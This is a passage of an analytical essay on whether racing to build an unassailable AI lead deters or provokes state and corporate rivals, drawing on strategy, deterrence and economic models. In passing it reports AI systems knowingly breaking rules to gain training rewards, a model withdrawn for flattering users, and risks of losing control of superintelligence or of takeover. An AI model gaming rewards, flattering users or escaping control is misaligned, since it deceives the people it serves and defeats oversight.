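# Building an AI lead to forestall hidden or future rivals: the arguments and the evidence

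## What the argument claims and what it assumes

American officials long thought it enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in certain key technologies. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, dropped that rule in a speech on 16 September 2022 (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Discussing export controls, he said the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He mentioned artificial intelligence elsewhere in the speech, as one of the computing technologies he expected to matter most in the coming decade. But the new rule was relevant to AI too, because developers train and run AI models on advanced chips.

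Unlike the old rule, the new one sets no point at which the lead is large enough. Officials can work out how large a lead is safe if they know where a competitor stands, but if they don't know, or fear competitors that have not appeared yet, they may well settle on "as large as possible." Sullivan was instead responding to a visible competitor that was determined to overtake the United States and ready to spend almost without limit. Some strategists, however, argue that whoever leads in AI should enlarge the lead now, before any rival, including one the leader cannot see, becomes able to threaten it. The argument has one version for states and another for companies. Most of the dispute is about whether such a build-up discourages rivals or creates them.

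### Leads, rivals and decisive advantage

A lead is the distance between the most capable actor and the next, in capability or in months. This distance often can't be measured. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asked which capabilities a lead is in, how large it is, and how long it lasts. A company might own the best frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) while a competitor owns more compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run such models). Which of them leads depends on which advantage one expects to matter more next year.

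Pre-emptive concentration is a leader's attempt to stop any rival from emerging, either by expanding its own capability or by denying inputs to others. Sullivan's speech included both. He cited the CHIPS Act, which put $52 billion into American semiconductor manufacturing and research, more in real terms than the Manhattan Project. He also cited export controls, which he had come to see, after the measures against Russia, as a way to hurt adversaries as well as a precaution. Companies do something similar, which economists call entry deterrence, when they build so much capacity that a potential competitor would find it unprofitable to enter the market.

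Denial requires knowing who the rival is. A government can withhold chips from a country it can name, but to withhold them from an unknown rival it has to restrict nearly everyone, including friendly buyers, who then have a reason to look for another supplier. A leader can expand without identifying the rival, but expansion leaves the rival's own resources untouched and works only if the rival sees the leader's build-up and gives up.

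An unseen rival may be a programme that already exists but is concealed, or one that does not exist yet. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper in the US Defense Department's online archive, describes the Manhattan Project as a "preemptive race" against a rival of the first kind, the supposed parallel work in Nazi Germany. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, the political scientist Robert Jervis explained why states also worry about future rivals. He argued that even a government certain that others mean well today cannot ignore the possibility that they will turn aggressive later, and that it cannot credibly guarantee its own future conduct to them either. Spies and inspectors can, at least in principle, find a concealed programme, but they cannot rule out that someone will start one later. The leader's own behaviour may also help to create a future rival.

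The leader hopes to gain a decisive strategic advantage, or fears that someone else will. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder "achieve complete world domination". That level depends on what everyone else has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. Advocates of racing tend to use softer words. Mateusz, who analyzed the racing argument at the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote of "robust military superiority" and that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats these as equivalent to Bostrom's term, which seems a little hasty, because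 a country could have robust military superiority and still be unable to dictate to a nuclear power. A good deal depends on whether an AI lead would deliver that superiority or the ability to dominate the world.

### The five premises

The case for pre-emptive concentration is rarely set out in full. Written as premises, it comes to this:

1. A large enough lead in AI gives its holder decisive power.
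2. A rival could reach that point unnoticed.
3. A leader that has gained such a lead can keep it.
4. Expanding lowers the chance of a rival more than it raises it.
5. The leader can control what it builds, and will use the power tolerably.

Mateusz similarly divides the argument into four theses about the United States. These are that AI able to give a superpower a decisive advantage is possible, that it would be good for the United States to develop it first, that the country can do so soon enough to justify the investment, and that racing remains its best option even after rivals react. Mateusz complains that people mostly argue about the last thesis and leave the others as background. None of the four, as stated, concerns concealment or how long a lead lasts, so premises 2 and 3 have to be added when the leader cannot see the rival.

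Premise 1 makes a rival's success frightening and one's own worth the sacrifice, so if it is false, the threat and the benefit are both smaller. Mateusz gives some reasons to doubt it. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to impose the outcome it wanted, and the people of North Sentinel Island, a few hundred at most, have kept outsiders away with stone-age tools. The wars are the better evidence. The island is a poor test because nobody able to subdue it has much to gain there, as Mateusz partly concedes.

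If the rival is a nuclear power, the question is whether AI could disarm it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the disagreement. Some analysts fear that AI could find an adversary's submarines and mobile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and that even a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

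A company would need an even larger lead. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, participants considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, pointed out that even a 10,000-fold rise in that team's productivity would leave it with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought a suddenly rich firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to conquer anybody. He wrote that very fast change could confer a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but otherwise he saw little reason to think AI exceptional.

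Premise 2 concerns surprise. The usual mechanism proposed is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then build even better ones, until progress is too fast for human researchers to keep up. It might begin around the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans at most cognitive work). A rival would not have to hide a fast explosion for as long as a slow one. Rendall and colleagues add that AI can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles, and that current measurements of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. This supports the premise, but it also makes it harder for the leader to judge its own lead, because it has to rely on the same poor measurements.

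It also makes premise 3 harder to defend. If a rival can come from behind without anyone noticing, a leader cannot be confident that it still leads. A leader could also lose its advantage in more ordinary ways. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived, and they expect that better algorithms will in the long run let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware, at which point a leader would have little left to deny its rivals. An advocate can reply that a lead need only last long enough to use. In GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, argues along these lines that the United States should build a technological lead over China and then use it to put safety first. But a leader that slows down for safety gives up some of its lead, so it needs some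 idea of how large that lead is.

Premise 5 combines two claims, one about engineering and one about politics. Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control less familiar than the older dangers of an arms race, and they call any analysis that ignores it drastically incomplete. Developers who race have less time to make a system pursue the aims they intended, and a leader that loses control of its superintelligence has in effect built a rival. On politics, they observe that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. Mateusz similarly worries that such power could corrupt the values of a small ruling group. Neither worry depends on what a foreign rival does, so premise 5 could fail even if the other four held.

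### How others may answer a leader

Premise 4 compares two effects, and strategists disagree most about the second, the chance that expansion produces the rival it was meant to prevent. The main reason to expect this is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety often make others less safe, and they respond in kind, although nobody may have wanted a contest. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978), the standard account, uses the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to protect its shipping, but any such fleet also threatened every state that had a coast to raid, trade to interrupt or colonies to cut off. When Germany began building a powerful navy before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no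 British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half right. The German navy was aimed at Britain, but the British overlooked that in any quarrel they could take Germany's colonies and trade hostage.

For Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends mainly on how much harm a state would suffer if it were caught behind. A state that can survive being cheated or overtaken has time to wait and see. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, he notes, opponents of a crash programme thought the country would be safe even if Russia gained a lead, while advocates thought catastrophe "all but certain" if the Russians got the weapon first. Premise 1 applies the advocates' view of the stakes to AI. This creates a difficulty for the argument as a whole, because if falling behind in AI means being dominated, the leader has the strongest possible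 reason to expand and everyone else has the strongest possible reason to prevent it. The argument therefore relies more heavily on premise 4 the more firmly one believes premise 1.

Jervis also doubted that a state could solve the problem by becoming so much stronger than the rest that it was invulnerable. Such a state could exploit others from a secure base, so they would grow apprehensive and arm. Balancing, which means arming or allying against the strongest power, doesn't require the misunderstanding that often feeds a security dilemma, since states may balance against a leader whose intentions they understand correctly. Jervis preferred passive invulnerability, which protects a state without giving it the means to threaten others. An AI lead built up to be decisive is nearly the opposite, because it would give the leader those means.

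Advocates answer that China would race whatever the United States did. Mateusz says this is the more common form of their case. If so, expansion adds little to the danger, and premise 4 becomes much easier to satisfy. But the claim covers only one visible rival, not third countries or companies that might stay out of the race if nobody frightened them into it.

A frightened rival may also go further than building its own AI and attack. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study by the American research organisation for the US Air Force, distinguishes two kinds of attack that politicians often treat as the same. A pre-emptive attack is an attempt to strike first when an enemy assault is believed to be imminent. RAND's model case is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, at the start of the Six-Day War. A preventive attack, such as Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq, responds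 to a more distant threat. The attacker chooses to fight sooner rather than later, usually because the enemy is growing stronger. The difference matters legally because truly pre-emptive attacks count as self-defence and preventive ones usually do not.

In AI, preventive action would mean force or sabotage against data centres or laboratories, either by the leader or by those who fear being left behind. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would readily start a war with a nuclear-armed state over seemingly harmless research, but they think the risk would rise if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. Pre-emptive concentration relies on factories and licences rather than bombs, but despite its name, its motive is preventive by RAND's test, because it responds to a threat that may be years away. According to RAND, striking early looks more attractive the more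 certain the threat is and the greater the advantage of going first. A leader can't be certain of a threat from a rival it hasn't seen, so its case for acting has to rest almost entirely on the size of that advantage.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Nobody has held a decisive strategic advantage through AI, so premise 1 has not been tested directly. The closest evidence comes from older technologies, above all nuclear weapons, and how far it applies to AI is a matter of judgment.

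Formal models are most useful on premises 2 and 4. A modeller can prove that, given certain payoffs and information, a bigger lead makes a rival quit or makes it gamble. The proof doesn't show whether real governments have those payoffs. Experiments and war games have people make these decisions, and can reveal reactions that a modeller would not have anticipated. But the players risk only a little money or time, and few of them have led a country.

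Historical cases involve real stakes and the right kind of decision-maker. They are good evidence on premises 2 and 3, because archives opened decades later often record what the hidden rival was doing and how long a lead lasted. They have a serious gap on premise 4, because a rival that saw the leader's strength and never started arming leaves almost no record. A collection of famous arms races will therefore make expansion look more provocative than it was. It is also easy to make the opposite error and credit a leader's strength for the absence of a challenger that might never have appeared anyway. Statistical studies can reduce both problems by including quiet years and unremarkable states. However, their results are averages over a past in which power meant ships, steel and soldiers, and strong states differ from weak ones in so many ways that it is hard to attribute any one effect to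 their strength.

The record of AI competition since 2022 involves the right technology and the actual governments and companies. It is useful evidence of how competitors respond to being denied technology and how quickly a lead shrinks. But it covers only four years and mostly one pair of countries, and it leaves out any well-hidden programme.

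## The case for an unassailable lead and the objections to it

### What a lead is for

The most complete lead imaginable would be a "singleton", which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and would have effective control over the major features of its world. The definition does not specify who would run the agency or how well they would run it.

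A country with a decisive strategic advantage would not automatically become a singleton, since it could be able to dominate everyone and still leave them alone. But fear of unseen rivals would give it a reason to become one. An advantage over today's competitors gives no protection against one that appears in ten years, after the leader's technology has spread. To be safe for good, the leader would need to stop anyone, anywhere, from becoming a rival, which in practice means having some power over what other countries build. Used this way, Bostrom's idea depends on premise 1 (a large enough lead is decisive) and premise 3 (the leader can keep it). It also depends heavily on premise 5 (the leader will use its power tolerably), because no outsider could correct a singleton that used its power badly.

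In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner compared the military advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons and wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He also thought a lead would make superintelligence safer. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", since the leader could "cash in" part of it to do extra work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intended. A country twelve months ahead could spend six of them on safety and still build superintelligence first, which a country one month ahead could not do. In his plan, Washington would then use its strong position to oversee an international safety regime.

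This is probably the best reason for wanting a large lead rather than a small one. It relies less on premise 3 than the argument for a singleton does, because the lead only has to last through the dangerous period. But the leader must choose to use its lead for safety, which is an easily overlooked part of premise 5. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has said it intends to pursue "global AI dominance" while showing little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. A leader also gets no safety benefit from its lead if it keeps all of it in reserve in case a hidden rival is closer than it appears.

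Dario Amodei proposed in October 2024 that the democracies should lead together, in what he called an "entente". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his hope that military superiority through AI would lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. An alliance would leave fewer capable states outside with a reason to balance against it than a purely American lead would. That makes premise 4, that expansion prevents more rivals than it creates, a little easier to accept. But an alliance does nothing to reassure the states outside it, and Katzke and Futerman think proposals like Amodei's give the Chinese and Russian governments clear reason to worry about their security.

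In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued for slower progress but still wanted the democracies to stay ahead. They can do both if their rivals also slow down. Otherwise, slowing down shortens their lead, as in Aschenbrenner's scheme.

### The race in Washington

Official statements put less weight on safety and more on winning. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that lawmakers fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A month later, Katzke and Futerman thought the idea had not yet affected policy much. Most officials still wanted a general technological advantage over China, which a country can pursue without racing to superintelligence.

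In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration wrote that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI*. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's September 2026 statement, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his assurance that the country was leading "China, and all others" and would continue to do so.

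These statements assume premise 1. They hardly need premise 2, that a rival could reach a decisive lead unnoticed, because everybody can see the main rival. But they do not specify what would count as winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a clear end state, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race, and that a decisive strategic advantage is the only plausible one in AI. If AI brings only large economic and military gains, the country that comes second can catch up later.

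American companies use the same language. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". OpenAI has argued that some regulations, such as those on using copyrighted material, would damage American prospects against China. Companies gain from lighter regulation whether or not this is true, so their agreement is weak evidence. Rendall and colleagues compare the lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. They also doubt that the US government has consistently acted on the rhetoric, because it has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

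### Speed as a way out of ambiguity

Some arguments for speed don't depend on winning. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous, and the political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks it could be safer. She thinks the danger lies in a "pre-AGI zone", in which everyone knows that transformative AI is coming but nobody can tell how far the others have got. States in that position assume the worst. Kreps compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union, deeply uncertain about each other, went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A rival's progress is even harder to judge with AI, because much of it lies in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. The longer states stay in this zone, the more chances they have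 to misjudge each other.

Kreps thinks governments could use AGI, once it arrives, to simulate how a blockade might escalate or how sanctions would hurt the country imposing them. Rivals that ran similar simulations would still have opposed interests, but they might agree on the likely consequences of a move.

Kreps's argument assumes that governments and companies can see one another's test results, the scale of training runs and other signs of capability, an assumption that an advocate of a large lead may not share. She admits that a state that opens up while its rival hides could end up worse off, and proposes that outsiders track compute and energy use. She also takes some comfort from the AI Action Plan's support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and examine. But a leader that hopes to stay beyond challenge has good reasons to conceal its progress,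 which would prolong the ambiguity. Kreps wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure "rather than as a secret weapon for whoever gets there first".

The other assumption is that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, the ambiguous period will be short whether or not anyone hurries. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, predicts in the next chapter that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. So Kreps argues for speed under fairly transparent conditions, which is quite different from arguing for pre-emptive concentration. Of the five premises, her argument needs only a version of the fourth, that moving faster calms rivals more than it alarms them.

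Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because competitors cut corners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if others do. Documents companies publish with new models typically describe outside testing lasting days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a model back for many months. Better procedures could explain some of the change, but Brundage argues that developers would then be fixing more of the known faults before release, and they are not. He cites a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that OpenAI had to withdraw it.

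His evidence comes from a close commercial contest, which limits what it shows about a comfortable lead. Advocates of concentration could even cite it for their own case, since a developer with no close competitor has less reason to cut a test short.

### Why rivals would resist

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing from its supporters' own premises. They accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. A rival with those beliefs, they argue, would see an American project as a threat to its existence and have good reason to steal the technology or stop the work, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even a limited nuclear strike. This would risk escalation, but the rival might prefer that risk to permanent insecurity. Some strategists would make the threat of such sabotage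 a deliberate deterrent. Better security does not solve the leader's problem, because a rival that can no longer keep pace by spying has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman allow that the danger of war would be small if the rival had not grasped the importance of superintelligence, if the leader could conceal its progress, or if the rival expected to win, but they object to relying on any of these conditions. If the rival does not understand what is at stake, it is not racing, so the leader has no reason to race either. Concealment is unlikely to work because the leader's data centres, energy use and supply chains would be visible. And the rival would expect to win only if the race were close, which would leave the leader no time to spend on safety.

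That last claim needs more argument when the worry is a future rival. A government may want to build its lead while others are not paying attention, so that they can't catch up once they notice. This is the most natural motive for concentrating against a rival that does not exist yet, and Katzke and Futerman do not really answer it. But an effort large enough to put a country beyond challenge is also likely to attract attention.

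Advocates can also doubt that rivals would act in time. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, which would at least make preventive war less likely. A government might also be unsure that an attack would end the rival's programme. So Katzke and Futerman have shown that an advocate can't easily believe both that winning would be decisive and that informed rivals would do nothing, but they haven't shown that rivals will be informed early enough to matter.

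They propose mutual restraint instead. They model the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustrative scoring, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these scores, a state does better on average by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above one in nine. They therefore think inspection could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough.

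Whether a state should race depends heavily on how bad a race is assumed to be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, and change two of the payoffs. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the lead may not prove decisive. Mutual restraint stays at 3 and being left behind stays at 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on their own numbers racing is never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should still race. They reply that a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. That may well be true, but a payoff table can't establish it, and advocates of premise 4 dispute it.

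Katzke and Futerman also describe how a rational government could choose to build superintelligence anyway. A government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not, and considers both outcomes equally bad, will go ahead. The 20% estimate is based on some evidence when the rival is visible, but is closer to a guess when the rival is unseen. If the guess were 5% instead, the same government would hold back.

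They think a hidden programme is unlikely at present, because the huge data centres it would need are easy to observe. That counts against premise 2. They concede that this could change if developers learn to spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms mean that much smaller training runs are enough.

### How the American aim looks from China

Whether China would resist an American bid for an unassailable lead depends partly on how Chinese leaders understand it. Katzke and Futerman report that Chinese strategists emphasise "asymmetric strategic stability", in which peace depends on each power remaining vulnerable to the other. Someone who thinks this way has little reason to distinguish an American lead meant for safety from one meant for domination, because either could end American vulnerability while leaving China's in place. China's official policy is never to use nuclear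 weapons first, but Katzke and Futerman note that its recent nuclear build-up has made some observers doubt that policy, and that an attack on data centres would not need nuclear weapons.

Even so, the Chinese government does not seem to be acting as if it faced an imminent bid for domination. Rendall and colleagues write that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the AI policy scholar Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found other signs that no real race was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, and researchers still moved between countries.

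Rendall and colleagues also point to an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence, so the situation may be changing. All this evidence also rests on how outside scholars read China's public conduct, which makes it good evidence against an open Chinese race but much weaker evidence against a secret one. If China is not racing, however, an American campaign to stay beyond its reach could give it a reason to start. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might then lose the race, since at most one side can win.

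### Whether anyone can get far enough ahead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also dispute premise 1, arguing that dominance may come only from a wide gap in AI capability, such as being at level 30 on an imagined scale while one's rivals are at level 15. Advocates of racing seem to assume instead that there is some level at which the owner dominates everyone below it. If a wide gap is needed, reaching each new level first is not enough, and the leader has to keep its rivals far behind.

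An unassailable lead is hard to keep when it is cheaper to follow than to lead. If extra data and computing power bring diminishing returns, each advance costs the leader more, while a follower can train its own models on the outputs of the leader's. A follower can also steal from the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose top level would stop a high-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Observers generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and no company could reach level 4 or 5 within a few months.

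A country that steals a model but has few chips can still run far fewer copies than the country it stole from. Brundage also thinks companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated spies, but expects countries behind the United States to be limited mainly by the computing power they have for adapting and running AI systems. An advocate of concentration can fairly conclude that a lead in chips would survive the loss of a lead in models. But a lead in chips would still be vulnerable to sabotage, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any serious race to provoke.

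The other reply concerns speed. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo recounts a similar objection, which includes the claim that coalitions would form against a front-runner. As his title indicates, he does not think continuous progress rules out a decisive advantage. One reason it might not is that a lead measured in months is worth more when technology moves faster. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI is likely to bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, a one-year lead would equal ten years of progress at the old pace, which is a long time in military technology.

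Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that an intelligence explosion could quickly open a wide gap, but they think it would also make the leader more likely to lose control, in which case no human government would have the advantage. Katzke and Futerman make much the same point. I think this is the hardest problem for the argument in its present form, because faster progress makes premise 1 more plausible but also makes it less plausible that the leader can control what it builds.

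### What nuclear weapons would still prevent

James Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues contains the most detailed case that even superintelligence would not be decisive. To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, a leader would need either a first strike that disarmed its opponent or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike has to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost at once. Thousands of steps must go right and nobody can rehearse the whole operation, so Fearon does not see how an AI could reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender can make the task harder by using decoys and choosing its moves at random. However intelligent an AI is, it can't predict a coin toss without the necessary information. Fearon also points out that a state could get around a perfect missile shield by smuggling in small nuclear devices, much as traffickers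 smuggle drugs.

Fearon uses North Korea to show how little size matters once a state has nuclear weapons. It has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, Fearon writes, a war between major powers resembled a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. Between nuclear powers it resembles an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of escalation, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. An AI-driven economic boom would therefore give a leader little power to conquer a nuclear-armed state, or to coerce it on a vital matter.

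One reply is that nobody can know what a superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who speculate about it may resemble gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon responds that if we may assume a superintelligence could do anything, no policy makes sense, including a race. On that assumption, nobody could safely trust even their own government with such godlike powers, so the rational course would be to destroy all work on superintelligence everywhere.

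A stronger reply comes from Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, who stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. A government that wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail may still attack. Fearon considers a premeditated first strike unlikely, but he accepts that even a partial weakening of deterrents could set off an expensive arms race and make a crisis more dangerous. His argument also leaves the country leading in AI with considerable freedom to act against countries without nuclear weapons, and in fights over territory that a nuclear power does not regard as vital.

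Among unseen actors, Fearon worries most about individuals and small groups that might use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. A US lead over China would do little to stop them. He thinks the United States and China may share an interest in keeping such capabilities from spreading, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear weapons, but he expects preventing their spread to be much harder because the same science has so many beneficial uses.

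### Control of the systems and of their owners

A leader that overcame its rivals would still have to control its own AI. A race would leave developers less time for alignment and, Rendall and colleagues argue, make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. They note that some AI systems already knowingly break rules to get the rewards used in training. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

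Advocates of speed reasonably answer that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and may eventually use them to do research, so slowing AI development would slow safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this argument but reject it. They argue that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one arrives, so they make less progress on safety at every level of capability. Much safety research also consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when a test finds some.

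A large lead is one thing that can allow a leader to pause development. Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest on this point, because the pressure to continue is greatest in a close race. But the argument works only if the leader will at some point consider its lead large enough, and a leader that fears rivals it can't see may never do so.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that states could improve safety without a lead by sharing solutions to parts of the alignment problem. Whoever finds a solution has a reason to share it, because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Similarly, during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

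Solving alignment would not settle who controls the system. Katzke and Futerman observe that if superintelligence gives a country a decisive advantage over other states, it gives the few people who control it a similar advantage over their own country. These people might belong to a company or to part of the national security establishment, and a coup backed by such a system would be far more likely to succeed. Aschenbrenner hoped to rely on "the wisdom of the Framers", meaning the checks and balances of the American constitution. Katzke and Futerman doubt that those checks could restrain so much power, especially if a small group had developed the system quickly and in secret.

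Advocates can answer that a Chinese monopoly would be worse. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by the United States would be preferable to one dominated by China or Russia, provided the United States remained liberal and democratic. They also mention a possible safeguard of building the system to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as one might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. But they doubt anyone would have time to work this out during a race.

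The comparison with a Chinese monopoly is most persuasive when China is close to achieving one. If the rival may not exist, the leading country would accept a definite concentration of power at home to avoid a possible one abroad. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the rival is, and the officials and executives best placed to judge this would also gain the power.

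## Models of whether a large lead discourages rivals or spurs them

### Capacity as a deterrent

Since the 1970s, economists have debated something close to premise 4, that expansion prevents more rivals than it creates, though they were writing about factories rather than data centres. Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that an incumbent can deter entry by building capacity and leaving part of it idle. If a newcomer arrives, the incumbent can use the idle capacity to push the price below what the newcomer needs to survive. Spence thought this worked partly because the investment is irreversible, which makes it harder to back out of than a verbal threat.

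But once the newcomer had built its own plant, flooding the market would hurt the incumbent too, and it might prefer to cut back and share. According to the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, the economist Avinash Dixit objected that Spence's equilibrium was not subgame-perfect, meaning it relied on a threat the incumbent would not want to carry out. Dixit (1979) pointed out that an established firm's decisions before entry influence what a newcomer expects to happen afterwards. In his 1980 article, as the lecture slides *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* summarise it, the incumbent moves first and makes an irrevocable investment that changes the conditions of later competition. A firm that has already paid for its plant only has to cover running costs on each extra unit, so it will want to produce a lot even with a competitor in the market, and the newcomer can foresee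 this and stay away.

Capacity deters entry only if the newcomer can see it, the incumbent can't undo it, and it changes what the incumbent would want to do after entry. AI data centres are easy to see, but they are less of a commitment than they look, because the owner can rent the chips to others or let them age without replacing them. Whether they change what happens after entry depends on who the rival is. A company with a great deal of spare compute could serve customers so cheaply that a start-up's investors give up. But a government that wants AI for its own security doesn't need to make a profit, so low prices won't keep it out.

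Even among companies, this kind of deterrence has limits. Schmalensee (1981) considered only threats that firms would carry out. He calculated that, under fairly standard assumptions about demand, the present value of the monopoly profit an incumbent can protect is at most the cost of building the smallest efficient competitor. He concluded that economies of scale were generally not an important barrier to entry. Advocates of concentration can reply that frontier models cost so much to develop that the limit is high, but better algorithms would lower both the cost and the limit.

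Extra capacity can also backfire. Ramey, in *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction*, considered firms with fixed costs that they can avoid by leaving the market. A newcomer may commit to so much capacity that it drives the incumbent out. To prevent this, the incumbent typically has to build less, and the higher the avoidable costs, the greater the reduction. Deneckere and Faith (2000), in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry*, however, had firms choose capacity and then compete on price, and found that an incumbent might keep idle capacity. Whether an incumbent should hold extra capacity therefore depends on how the firms would compete after entry, which is hard to know for a technology that nobody has built yet.

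### When a small lead is enough

A patent race looks more like the race to superintelligence that its advocates describe, because there is one prize and the losers lose what they spent. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues studied when such races stay competitive and when they become monopolies. They found that under some conditions a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can pre-empt its rivals.

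Suppose that both firms always know who is ahead and that the leader can match any effort the follower makes. If the follower works harder, so does the leader, and the leader still finishes first. The follower foresees this and never starts. Spending money to build a huge lead would then be wasteful, because a one-day lead deters the follower as well as a one-year lead does.

A small lead no longer drives rivals out if the follower can leapfrog, which means overtaking the leader to become the new favourite. The leader then needs to be far enough ahead that one breakthrough elsewhere would not erase its advantage. Fudenberg and colleagues measure who is behind by the expected time remaining until discovery, so a company with the weaker model today could be ahead because it has found a better method. Leapfrogging seems possible in AI, where followers can learn cheaply from the leader and a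 good algorithm can partly make up for missing chips. This is a reason to want a large lead, but also to doubt that any affordable lead would be large enough.

The follower must also know that it is behind. If either side can hide its progress, the follower may have no reason to quit. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) is one of the economics papers that model this case separately.

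A firm that drops out of a patent race loses nothing more and can invent something else. Dropping out of an AI race for decisive power is much more dangerous, because it may leave a state at the winner's mercy.

### How much the rival has at stake

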